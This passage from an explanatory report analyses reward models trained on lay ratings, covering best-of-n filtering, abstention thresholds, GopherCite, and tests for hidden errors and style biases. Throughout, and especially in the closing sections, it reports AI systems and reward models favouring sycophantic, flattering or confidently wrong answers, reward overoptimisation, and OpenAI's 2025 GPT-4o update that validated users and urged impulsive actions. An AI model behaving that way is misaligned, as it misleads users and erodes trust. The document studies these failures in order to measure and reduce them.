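This reveals how much raters care about a dangerous interaction, but not which medicines interact. Lang and Forré propose getting the facts from a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that contains knowledge the raters lack. Its internal representation of an answer serves as the informed reading. The developer also needs a rater's reading, which misses what the raters miss. They could get it by prompting the model to "Think about the following input like a typical human evaluator", or by using an earlier, less capable version of the model. They would then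 fit a linear score that predicts the ratings from the rater's reading, and apply the same weights to the informed reading. The model of the rater does not have to be exact, as long as it can represent the same values and ratings as the true one and leaves no ambiguity.

Lang and Forré ran no experiments, and they call constructing the rater's reading the most speculative part of their proposal. A prompt may change what a model writes without removing knowledge from its internal representation. If so, the method would reduce to ordinary reward-model training, which in their framework learns the raters' evaluation, including their false beliefs.

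Beliefs can also shift from one rating task to the next. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) found in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* that priming people's beliefs about what an AI agent can do could change their preferences. Developers who model raters' beliefs would have to check that their model of those beliefs still holds after changing the instructions.

### From easy questions to hard ones

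A developer can avoid modelling raters' beliefs by collecting ratings only on questions they can judge. This works if the reward model learns to recognise correct answers in a way that generalises to harder questions.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested the idea on models that answer questions rather than on reward models. They trained or prompted language models with either easy or hard examples and tested them on hard questions. Their measure was the share of the benefit of hard examples that easy ones also provide:

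(Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

The share is the gain in accuracy on hard questions from easy examples, divided by the gain from hard examples, with both gains measured against accuracy with no examples. Across four datasets of science questions, trivia and school mathematics, the share was usually between 70% and 100%. On college science questions, it was 74% with eighth-grade science examples and 57% with third-grade ones, so it may fall as the gap in difficulty between the examples and the questions grows.

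Hase and colleagues also compared training on easy and hard questions when some labels were wrong, assuming that hard questions have twice the error rate of easy ones. Once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong, training on the easy questions gave better results on hard questions. For a developer with lay raters, this is an argument for leaving out comparisons that require knowledge of pharmacology, even if the reward model will later have to score such answers.

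Hase and colleagues think that easy examples work by drawing out knowledge the model already has. If so, easy examples would help little where the model lacks that knowledge. The researchers also could not rule out that the models had seen some of the test questions in their original training, and they could test only on questions whose answers people know.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) ran the corresponding experiment with reward models in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*. They used competition mathematics problems graded from 1 to 5 for difficulty. They trained reward models to judge solutions, and often individual steps, using only problems from levels 1 to 3. For each test problem, a language model wrote many solutions. The researchers grouped the solutions by final answer, added up the reward model's scores in each group and returned the answer with the highest total. This beat a majority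 vote, by a larger margin on the harder problems.

The transfer was less impressive when a 7-billion-parameter model was trained against the reward model. In one set of runs, accuracy rose from 28.2% to 45.4% on the easy problems and from 12.2% to 14.9% on the hard ones. But a run that rewarded only correct final answers to easy problems reached 14.1% on the hard ones, a difference of about two problems.

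The result on programming was clearer. Using a reward model trained on introductory problems to choose from 16 programs raised the success rate on interview-level problems to 10.7%, from 3.3% for a single program. Code Llama, the 2023 model that wrote the programs, failed most of the hard problems either way.

Sun and colleagues assumed good supervision on the easy problems, with labels recording whether a solution was correct. Lay ratings record which answer someone preferred, so a reward model trained on them can learn something other than correctness. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a Bradley-Terry reward model has difficulty learning whether a mathematical answer is correct, and relies on features such as the solution's level of detail. The detailed solution may usually be the correct one on easy problems, but long, detailed solutions to hard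 problems can be wrong.

In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) studied training with unreliable supervision, which they simulated with small language models and people under time pressure. They concluded that repeatedly improving the labels matters more than optimising a model on preferences. This is a reason to doubt that a model will learn what is correct from poor comparisons by itself.

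A more basic objection is that the reward model may learn to predict what raters would believe. On easy questions, this usually gives the same result as judging whether an answer is correct. Suppose all raters pick the true answer in 950 of 1,000 comparisons, and a false answer that matches a popular belief in the other 50. A reward model that scores answers only on whether they are true does best by scoring each true answer 2.94 points above the false one, which gives an average loss of 0.20. One that predicts what raters believe can bring its loss close to 0. Training therefore pushes the reward model towards predicting raters' beliefs, even though the raters are right 95% of the time.

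If the developer finds and removes the 50 mistaken comparisons, rewarding what is true and rewarding what raters believe fit the remaining 950 equally well. The reward model's behaviour on harder questions then depends on which of the two is easier for it to learn, given its earlier training. Hase and colleagues suggest that language models may contain a representation of truthfulness that works the same way on easy and hard questions, and that training on easy ones encourages them to use it. This would favour truth, but their experiments used correct labels or simulated errors, so they did not test it against a false belief that raters share.

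To test what a reward model learns when raters cannot tell which answer is right, a developer needs questions with settled answers that most lay raters get wrong. Whether grapefruit juice is safe with simvastatin could be one, if most raters take Drug Safety Update's warning about the combination for nonsense. If a reward model trained only on ratings of easier questions still scores the warning above a confident denial, it has learned something about grapefruit that its raters could not have taught it.

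## Filtering answers with the reward model

A developer who uses a reward model as a filter leaves the policy unchanged and uses the scores to decide which of the policy's answers, if any, to show the user.

### Choosing an answer, or declining to give one

Best-of-n sampling works because the policy picks each next word partly at random, so its n answers to the same question differ. The system returns the one with the highest score:

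y* = argmax r(x, yᵢ), for i = 1, …, n

Here y₁ to yₙ are the answers to question x, and argmax picks the one with the largest score r. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics behind that method, describes filtering as a search for a high-scoring answer among those the policy can already write. Filtering needs no further training and works with almost any model, but the system has to write and score n answers for every one it returns.

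With an abstention threshold t, the system replies "I don't know" if all n answers score below t. Raising t makes the system answer fewer questions. It gets a larger share of those it answers right only if the low-scoring answers were mostly wrong.

Unlike best-of-n, filtering with a single threshold for all questions requires scores that are comparable across questions. The Bradley-Terry loss does not guarantee this. A comparison also does not show whether the preferred answer was good, since the rater may have picked the better of two bad ones. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) tests a reward model that can also reject answers as unacceptable, but only in a small simulation with film reviews.

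### Why more samples stop helping

Suppose the patient on simvastatin asks about clarithromycin, and half of the policy's answers are clearly wrong, like the remark about winter infections. Another 30% contain a hidden error, like the reassuring "Yes", and 20% are correct. The reward model has learned from lay raters to give clearly wrong answers a low score. It gives all the others the same high score, so the system picks among those at random.

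With one answer, accuracy is 20%. With four, the chance that all are clearly wrong is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. In the other 93.75% of cases, the system returns an answer that passed the filter, and 40% of such answers are correct. Accuracy is therefore 0.9375 × 0.4, or 37.5%.

| Answers drawn (n) | Correct | Hidden error | Clearly wrong, or "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| 2 | 30% | 45% | 25% |
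| 4 | 37.5% | 56.25% | 6.25% |
| 8 | 39.8% | 59.8% | 0.4% |
| 16 | 40.0% | 60.0% | under 0.01% |

Drawing more answers never raises accuracy above 40%, because each answer that passes the filter has the same 40% chance of being correct, however many the policy writes. This limit comes from the filter. The chance that the policy writes at least one correct answer in 16 is 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or 97%, so a perfect filter would nearly always have one to return.

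The filter also doubles the share of hidden errors, from 30% to 60%. The patient would have ignored half of the unfiltered answers as useless, but almost all of the filtered answers are relevant and sound sensible, even though most of them are false.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula for a filter that accepts or rejects answers and picks at random among those it accepts:

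Sₙ = (a / s) · (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)

Sₙ is the accuracy with n answers, a is the probability that an answer is correct and passes, and s is the probability that an answer passes, correct or not. The first factor, a/s, is the share of passing answers that are correct, and it does not depend on n. The second factor is the probability that at least one answer passes, which approaches 1 as n grows. In the simvastatin example, a is 0.2 and s is 0.5.

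If the system responds "I don't know" whenever no answer passes the filter, the formula gives an accuracy of 40% on the questions it does answer, whether it draws one answer or sixteen. Drawing sixteen instead of one raises the share of questions it answers from half to nearly all.

To raise the ceiling, the developer has to lower the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that pass. In the example, 30 of every 80 wrong answers pass. A ceiling of 80% would require letting through only 5, which means catching 25 of the 30 hidden errors. Ratings from people who cannot see those errors provide little basis for catching them.

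The ceiling is lower on hard questions, even with the same false positive rate. A much better filter might pass every correct answer and only 5% of wrong ones. If half of the policy's answers to a question are correct, about 5% of the answers that pass are wrong, but if only 5% of its answers are correct, 49% of those that pass are wrong. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on mathematical reasoning, proves a version of this, showing that the more attempts a policy needs before an answer passes, the more likely that answer is to be a false positive. When human experts rechecked a sample of passing answers, the share of false positives also rose with the number of attempts.

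Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the harm such errors do when the answers are computer programs. Their filter was the short set of tests that comes with HumanEval, a programming benchmark. They then used a much longer set of tests to identify which of the passing programs were correct. They generated 200 programs for each task, and counted a correct program as a gain of 1, a faulty one that passed as a loss of between 0 and 8, and no passing program as 0. Even if computing was free, the best number of attempts was often below 10. When the loss from a faulty program was larger than the gain from a correct one, the best number was sometimes zero.

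By the same accounting, the patient gets a correct answer that brings some benefit 40% of the time and a false one that does some harm 60% of the time. If a false answer does more than two thirds as much harm as a correct one does good, the patient is better off without the system. In that case, drawing more answers makes things worse, because it replaces useless answers with dangerous ones.

So far, every passing answer has had the same score. Real scores differ, and as n grows, the system increasingly returns the highest-scoring answers. Iyengar shows that accuracy then approaches the proportion of these top answers that are correct, which can be lower than the proportion among all passing answers. Suppose that a tenth of all the policy's answers are especially reassuring and score highest, but only a fifth of them are correct. The other passing answers are correct 45% of the time, which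 leaves the overall proportions as before. Accuracy now rises from 20% to 34% at n = 4, then drops to 25% at n = 16 and returns to 20% by n = 64. This decline is called overoptimisation. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports it in many reward models on a programming benchmark with up to 32 answers.

Checking answers with a second model helps less than one might hope, because models can share mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of the eight language models acting as judges. A majority vote among judges raises the highest accuracy that filtering can reach only if it increases the acceptance of correct answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of wrong ones. On those problems, it increased the acceptance of wrong answers by the larger factor. Two reward models would probably also share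 mistakes if people with the same beliefs rated their training data.

### GopherCite

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind system that uses both best-of-n sampling and an abstention threshold. GopherCite is built from Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Like OpenAI's WebGPT from the same period, it answers questions with quotes from the web. Each answer consists of a short claim and a word-for-word quote from a page that Google Search returned.

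Raters saw a question and two answers, each with its quote and the title of the page. They could not look anything up. For each answer, they ticked two boxes if they applied:

- *Plausible* meant a "reasonable reply to the question if you were having a conversation". An answer that was off-topic or incoherent failed, as did one that did not clearly make sense as a reply.
- *Supported* meant that the quote was "sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true". An answer failed if the rater needed any further information, or happened to know that it was false.

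The first box excludes clearly wrong answers and little else. The second has raters answer a question about a passage in front of them instead of a question about the world, which lay raters often can't answer. The instructions warned raters that an answer might be false or even a deliberate lie, but told them to assume that Wikipedia is always correct.

Raters then chose the answer they preferred. If only one of the two had both ticks, they had to choose that one. Otherwise they could go by helpfulness, brevity and fluent English. They could also declare a tie or say they were unsure. They had to explain each choice in at least seven words.

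Like Sparrow's raters, GopherCite's were UK graduates with English as their first language. To select them, Menick and colleagues rated 20 comparisons themselves, then gave the same 20 to 100 people on a crowdsourcing platform. They kept the 24 who agreed with them at least 85% of the time on each kind of judgement. Three more rounds brought the pool to 113 "super raters", who supplied all the human ratings used in training.

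The reward model's training set had 33,242 pairs of answers. Of these, 27,425 came from questions in ordinary question-answering datasets. Menick and colleagues constructed the other 5,817 from FEVER, a collection of claims that people had checked against Wikipedia. For some pairs, they turned a claim into a yes-or-no question and marked the answer that fitted the evidence as preferred. In others, the same answer appeared once with its real quote and once with random sentences, which trained the reward model to prefer relevant quotes.

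The reward model started as a 7-billion-parameter version of Gopher. Its input was the question, the claim and the quote, without the rest of the web page, so it had the same evidence as the raters. Training combined two losses:

L = ½ · (L_preference + L_both)

L_preference measures how badly the model predicts which answer raters preferred. L_both, the auxiliary loss, measures how badly it predicts whether an answer received both ticks. The ticks rate each answer on its own, so they may have helped put answers to different questions on a common scale.

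When a user asks a question, GopherCite fetches several web pages and cycles through them to write up to 64 answers, each based on one page. It then returns the answer with the highest score from the reward model.

Menick and colleagues tested this on Natural Questions, a dataset of questions that people typed into Google. Raters judged the system's first answer both plausible and supported for 50.4% of the questions. Best-of-64 raised this to 80.0%, close to the 83.5% for answers and passages chosen by the people who compiled the dataset. On questions from a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations, best-of-64 raised the share from 36.4% to 57.9%. The share reached 66.9% when they used best-of-16 with a policy they had also trained against the reward model.

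On Natural Questions, about 90% of the answers were plausible, so the filter had few off-topic or incoherent answers to remove. Most of the gain came from rejecting answers that their quotes did not support. Raters could not have seen many of these faults without the quotes, so showing the evidence raises the limit on how much filtering can help, which drawing more answers cannot do.

Abstaining when the reward model's score was low also improved the quality of the answers. When GopherCite answered only the 70% of Natural Questions on which its answers scored highest, raters found more than 90% of those answers plausible and supported. On the Reddit questions, the figure was more than 80%. A threshold on the reward model's score also did better than one on the probability that the policy assigned to its answer. But abstaining withholds good answers as well as bad ones. Without abstention,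 80% of the answers to the 115 Natural Questions were good, which is 92 good answers and 23 bad ones. At 90% quality on about 80 questions, the system keeps 72 good answers and 8 bad ones, so it withholds about 20 good answers and 15 bad ones.

All of these results depend on the judgement of raters. For Natural Questions, three raters judged each answer, and they came from the same pool of 113 people who had produced the training data. If those people shared a blind spot, it would have affected the reward model and the test in the same direction. Raters could also skip questions. Menick and colleagues kept only the 115 of 307 questions for which every system had a rating, and these may have been easier to judge than the rest. *GopherCite* (2022), DeepMind's announcement, nevertheless describes the 80% as the share of questions that the system answered "correctly" and with satisfactory evidence,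 which is more than raters were asked to judge with the two boxes.

### Supported but not true

Menick and colleagues checked the difference with TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite a common misconception or fiction as the answer. In one test, a group of raters judged the answers and quotes in the usual way. In the other, raters saw only the claim, next to the benchmark's lists of correct and incorrect answers.

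| | Plausible and supported | Truthful and informative | Truthful | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher without quotes | not tested | 21.2% | 31.0% | 82.2% |
| GopherCite, best-of-16 | 59.3% | 22.2% | 22.4% | 96.9% |

Of GopherCite's answers, 59.3% were plausible and supported but only 22.4% were truthful, so at least 37% were plausible and supported but not truthful. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative hardly changed between Gopher and GopherCite, although truthfulness fell from 31.0% to 22.4%. TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as truthful, and Gopher gave truthful but uninformative replies to 9.8% of the questions, compared with 0.2% for GopherCite. The two systems differ in their training as well as in the use of best-of-16, so the table shows the effect of the whole method and not of the filter alone.

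When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page on the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it answered "burn them" and gave a quote about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters marked both answers as plausible and supported. Their comments suggest that they knew the claims were not literally true, so they could have rejected both answers, as they had been instructed to do. But the form drew their attention to whether the quote matched the claim, and in both cases it did.

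Menick and colleagues see a deeper cause in the requirement to quote. Whether the system gives a true answer depends partly on whether someone has published it. Hardly anyone writes a web page to say that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so the true answer has no quote to support it, while the slogan is easy to find. When asked how much of the brain people use, GopherCite correctly answered "all of it", because articles have been written to debunk the 10% myth.

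A medical answer can go wrong in the same way even when its source isn't fiction. A sentence saying that patients may continue their statin with clarithromycin could come from a page about rosuvastatin. If the quote leaves out the drug's name, it appears to support the false "Yes" about simvastatin. Menick and colleagues mention the related problem of selective evidence, such as citing one study when several others failed to replicate it.

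### What the filter adds to present models

Gopher's first answers failed the raters' test about half the time on fairly simple questions. Leading models now seldom write anything off-topic or incoherent, which leaves a filter of this kind less to do. If a share c of a model's answers is clearly wrong and a share p is correct, removing every clearly wrong answer raises accuracy by at most

p / (1 − c) − p = p · c / (1 − c)

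This is 20 percentage points in the simvastatin example, where c is 50% and p is 20%. For a model with 2% clearly wrong answers, 18% with hidden errors and 80% correct, it is 1.6 points.

Actual reward models can beat this limit if their scores also reflect which plausible answers are correct. *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (Fan, Pu and colleagues, 2026) tested one on four sets of multiple-choice medical questions. It scored each step of an answer's reasoning based on clinical guidelines and medical literature, not lay opinion. Using its scores to choose among 16 answers by Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, raised average accuracy from 63.5% for a single answer to 70.0%.

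The advantage seems to shrink as the policy improves. Fan and colleagues also compared best-of-16 with a method that needs no reward model, in which a model trains on its own most frequent answers and then takes a majority vote among 16. With Qwen3 models, best-of-16 was 7.2 points ahead at 1.7 billion parameters, 3.3 points ahead at 4 billion and 0.9 points behind at 8 billion. This evidence is indirect, because the self-training may simply work better on larger models.

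The pattern is similar in other specialist subjects. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) drew 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B and used the reward model that ranked highest on a standard benchmark to select among them. The questions included graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond and questions on many academic and professional subjects from MMLU-Pro.

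| | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 42.9% | 69.9% |
| Most frequent of 100 answers | 47.4% | 74.4% |
| Best of 100 by the reward model | 49.7% | 77.0% |
| At least one of 100 correct | 81.0% | 92.0% |

Choosing answers with the reward model scored about 7 points higher than taking the first answer, but less than 3 points higher than counting votes. The gap between the reward model and the last row overstates how many correct answers it missed, since a model that guesses 100 times on a multiple-choice question will often hit the right option by luck. Averaging the scores of ten leading reward models gave only 41.3% on GPQA Diamond, which is worse than taking the first answer. A combination of 33 reward models and language-model judges, weighted by their estimated accuracy, reached 72.1%. So correct answers were often available, but the single reward model failed to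 pick them.

How well a reward model filters answers depends heavily on how accurately it judges facts. *RewardBench 2* (2025) had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers on seven tests, including mathematics, programming and trivia. The models' average scores on the benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with their results as filters, and the factuality section was the best predictor. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) compared an ordinary 27-billion-parameter reward model with a 7-billion-parameter one that writes out its reasoning before judging. The smaller model chose better answers in several scientific and technical subjects but sometimes did worse in areas that rely on general knowledge.

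Other evidence suggests that reward models often score answers on their coherence. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) removed the question from the reward models' input in a best-of-n test on reasoning problems, and accuracy fell only slightly. Pairing solutions with the wrong questions reduced accuracy more, in one set of tests to an average of 24.0%, below the baseline of 24.8%. A filter like this would catch the remark about winter infections but would probably pass a coherent argument for continuing simvastatin.

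The models that wrote the answers in these experiments are much weaker than today's leading ones, and none of the experiments isolates the effect of lay ratings. A filter trained on such ratings can still be worthwhile for a strong model because it can require few extra answers. The system can write one answer, score it, and write another only if the first falls below the threshold. If 2% of answers are clearly wrong, this takes an average of 1.02 answers per question and reaches 81.6% accuracy, the same as best-of-16. The remaining 18.4% are all hidden errors.

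## Testing whether the reward model prefers wrong answers that sound right

A developer cannot tell from lay ratings how many hidden errors pass the filter. To count them, the developer needs an expert or a *verifier* to identify which answers are correct. A verifier is an automatic check of correctness, such as unit tests for a program or comparison with a known answer.

### Building the test

The developer starts with questions that have settled answers and collects one true and one false answer to each, using an expert or a verifier to tell them apart. Lay raters then judge whether the false answers are correct. These raters should be new to the project but have the same time and material as the raters who produced the training data. The developer classes a false answer as clearly wrong if most of them reject it, and as containing a hidden error if most accept it. Some of the true answers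 should sound wrong, like the warning about grapefruit juice, because a reward model can also fail by marking those down.

The two answers in a pair should match in length, tone and layout, so that only their content differs. The developer then rewrites both in a second style without changing what they claim. For the question about simvastatin and clarithromycin, this produces four answers. A reward model might score them as follows (the numbers are invented):

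| | Plain wording | Confident wording |
|---|---|---|
| True "No" | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| False "Yes" | 0.6 | 1.3 |

Here, being true adds 0.4 points to an answer's score and confident wording adds 0.7. The reward model scores the true answer higher when both answers have the same style. But the confident false answer beats the plain true one by 0.3 points, so under the Bradley-Terry formula the reward model predicts that 57% of raters will prefer the false answer.

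A test with only one true and one false answer per question can miss this preference. If an expert writes the true answers carefully and someone else writes the false ones hastily, the developer compares a score of 1.7 with a score of 0.6. The reward model passes easily, but most of the difference comes from the wording.

Rewriting can also change the facts. A more confident version of the "No" might drop the words "until you have finished the clarithromycin" and tell the patient to stop their statin for good. The expert therefore has to check the rewritten answers too.

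### How 90% accuracy can hide guessing

*RewardBench* (2024), an early benchmark for reward models, measures accuracy as the percentage of pairs in which the answer known to be better gets the higher score. A developer who uses this measure should report it separately for clearly wrong answers and for answers with hidden errors.

Suppose a test has 1,000 pairs. In 800 of them the false answer is clearly wrong, and in 200 it contains a hidden error.

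| | Clearly wrong (800 pairs) | Hidden error (200 pairs) | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model A | 100% | 50% | 90% |
| Reward model B | 89% | 89% | 89% |

Reward model A has the higher overall accuracy, although it does no better than chance on hidden errors. If half the pairs contained hidden errors, A would score 75% and B would still score 89%. Overall accuracy therefore depends on the mix of pairs, and a test with many absurd answers gives a high score to a reward model that has learned only to reject absurdity.

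The number of hidden errors also limits the precision of the result. With 200 pairs, a measured accuracy of 50% has a 95% confidence interval of about 43% to 57%, which is too wide to distinguish a reward model that picks at random from one that has a slight bias towards a popular false belief.

Accuracy on pairs measures only whether the reward model ranks two answers correctly. A developer who uses an abstention threshold also needs the false positive rate, split in the same way. In the earlier example of a filter for answers about simvastatin, the rate was 37.5% overall, but zero for clearly wrong answers and 100% for those with hidden errors.

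### Raters and confident answers

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested the raters themselves. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group of crowdworkers marked ten kinds of error, and another group scored overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

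To check that crowdworkers were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues included some answers to a different prompt. Crowdworkers scored these off-topic answers below the text shown beside them more than 97% of the time. But they also marked these answers as factually wrong more often, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the prompt. The researchers suspect that raters form an overall impression first, which influences how they judge each kind of error.

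In the second experiment, five language models wrote 1,500 texts, some of them under hidden instructions about style. One instruction was to write cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, and another was to write "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Crowdworkers again marked the errors. The researchers carefully annotated 300 of the texts themselves to estimate the true error rates. The figures below exclude texts in which the model refused to answer.

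| Style | Texts with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers marked the fewest factual errors in the authoritative texts, which contained the most. By contrast, crowdworkers and researchers differed on relevance by at most about 4 percentage points in any style. Technical language did not significantly affect how many factual errors the crowdworkers marked.

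The crowdworkers could have found many of the errors they missed, because their instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for each pair of texts and a median of more than £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair.

The experiment did not hold content constant. The cautious texts tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, so the comparison needs the researchers' own annotation. Hosking and colleagues concede that this annotation is not strictly unbiased, and with about 60 texts in each style, the 24.6% represents about 14 texts. The gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large for these weaknesses to explain, but the exact figures are uncertain.

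Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with quality scores. This does not show that an assertive tone raises the score, since people may also find a good answer more assertive.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) came across a similar problem by accident in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained open models with up to 13 billion parameters on answers that ChatGPT had given to other people. About 70 crowdworkers then compared the models' answers to 255 new prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

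The researchers were surprised by this result and tested the models on Natural Questions, the same dataset of Google queries that Menick and colleagues used for GopherCite. The original 13-billion-parameter model answered 20% of the questions correctly, and training on ChatGPT's answers lowered this to 15%. ChatGPT scored 31%.

The imitation models had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT used a list, the share of the model's answers that also used one rose from 13% to 81%, and the share with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. When asked how one machine-learning algorithm improves on another, an imitation model gave an answer with the same layout as ChatGPT's (an overview, a list of differences and a summary), but the content was completely wrong.

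Before this training, the models often failed to follow instructions, and afterwards they stayed on task. The crowdworkers were not simply fooled, because this is a real improvement that raters can see. They never judged the answers to Natural Questions, so the experiment doesn't measure how many of those errors they would have caught. But it does show that raters can judge a model nearly equal to one that knows far more.

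### Length, lists, jargon and vagueness

A reward model can exaggerate its raters' preferences. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured this with pairs of answers that differ mainly in one feature. They used GPT-4o to make an answer more verbose, for instance, and then to rewrite the result without the verbosity. They compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, so any traces of the rewriting would be present in both.

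The researchers made 100 pairs for each of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Three crowdworkers judged each pair, and the majority's choice counted as the human preference. The researchers then calculated *skew* and *miscalibration* for four open reward models. Skew is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives a higher score to the version with more of the feature. Miscalibration is the share in which the reward model and the human majority prefer different versions.

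The models preferred the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs and the more verbose version in 60.1%. Miscalibration averaged 39.4% across the five features. It exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness, so picking at random would have matched the crowdworkers' choices more often on those two features. It was lowest for lists, at about 15%, because the crowdworkers liked lists too.

Comparing average preferences alone can miss disagreement on individual pairs. On flattery, the reward models and the crowdworkers had similar average preferences but disagreed on about 40% of the pairs. Two judges who each pick the flattering version half the time, independently of each other, have the same average preference but disagree on half the pairs.

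Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the cause in 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data. When only one answer in a pair used list formatting, it was the preferred answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. By the score-gap formula, these shares correspond to leads of 0.64 and 0.18 points. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with the crowdworkers' choices but +0.36 with the reward models' choices. This may be because jargon in ordinary answers often comes with useful detail, whereas the rewriting added only the jargon.

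To reduce the bias, the researchers trained the reward models further on new pairs. They took answers that had lost their original comparisons, rewrote them to add a feature such as jargon, and labelled them as losers again. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose by about 4 points for flattery and 5 for lists. The models' average scores on RewardBench stayed essentially the same, so a good score on that benchmark is weak evidence that a model lacks these biases.

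This experiment compares reward models with the preferences of crowdworkers, who may prefer false answers. If people and reward models both favour a false answer because it is a neat list, miscalibration is zero. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of lay ratings, because the training data combined several datasets.

Such tests are still needed when using an automatic fact-checker. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examined several rewards meant to measure factuality and found that some favor length, format or brevity instead. One gave higher scores to answers with more filler claims.

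### Agreeing with the user

A false answer can also sound right because it repeats what the user already believes. *Sycophancy* is the tendency to flatter users or agree with them even when they are wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested for it with 266 common misconceptions. A user stated each misconception and asked for a comment, and the researchers compared three kinds of reply: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive reply that agreed with the user.

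The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the persuasive false reply higher than the bare correction 95% of the time. Most of that figure may reflect style, since the bare correction gave no details. The explained correction is a fairer comparison, and the reward model usually scored it higher than the false reply. But on the hardest misconceptions, those that Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, the false reply scored higher 45% of the time.

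Five crowdworkers also compared each false reply with the explained correction. They had no internet access and were not the users who held the misconception. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

The false replies were unusually strong because Sharma and colleagues generated 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one that scored highest on a related reward model. The 45% therefore applies to falsehoods selected for high scores on a similar model, and ordinary false answers would probably win less often. But best-of-n sampling selects replies in the same way. When the researchers used Claude 2's reward model to choose among 4,096 replies from a model instructed to be sycophantic, the chosen reply was sycophantic for about 75% of the hardest misconceptions. With a filter that always preferred a truthful reply, the figure would have been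 about 25%.

The reward model chose truthful replies somewhat more often when a request for truthful answers was added to the conversation it scored. So it could detect more false replies than its ordinary scores suggested.

To see whether this came from the ratings, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 label 23 features in 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data, then used the features to predict which answer people had preferred. No single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors, but truthfulness also raised the probability.

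More recent work attributes less sycophancy to preference data. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in three families of open models. It concludes that most sycophancy arises before training on preferences, during pre-training on large amounts of text and training on sample answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets and found that preferred answers were, on average, only somewhat more validating than rejected ones. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

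A reward model that merely fails to penalise sycophancy will leave in place any sycophancy the policy learned earlier, so it needs testing even if the ratings did not cause the problem. The test should also include cases where the user is right, because otherwise a reward model that always favours contradicting the user would get a perfect score.

The best-known case involved feedback from users rather than paid ratings. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Its training had included an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The company's early assessment was that this and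 other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In its first statement, reproduced in a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

People who click thumbs-up are judging a reply to their own message, often about their own plans or beliefs. They have no instructions and usually no second answer to compare it with. Paid raters normally read someone else's conversation, which Sharma and colleagues expected to make ratings more reliable. The GPT-4o case is therefore weak evidence about paid ratings. OpenAI also published no figures separating the effect of the thumbs-up ratings from that of the other changes.

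The incident is better evidence about testing. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. It released the update because of the users' reactions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

### What correctness benchmarks measure

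Several public benchmarks test reward models on answers whose correctness does not depend on raters' preferences. They differ in where the wrong answers come from and who decides they are wrong.

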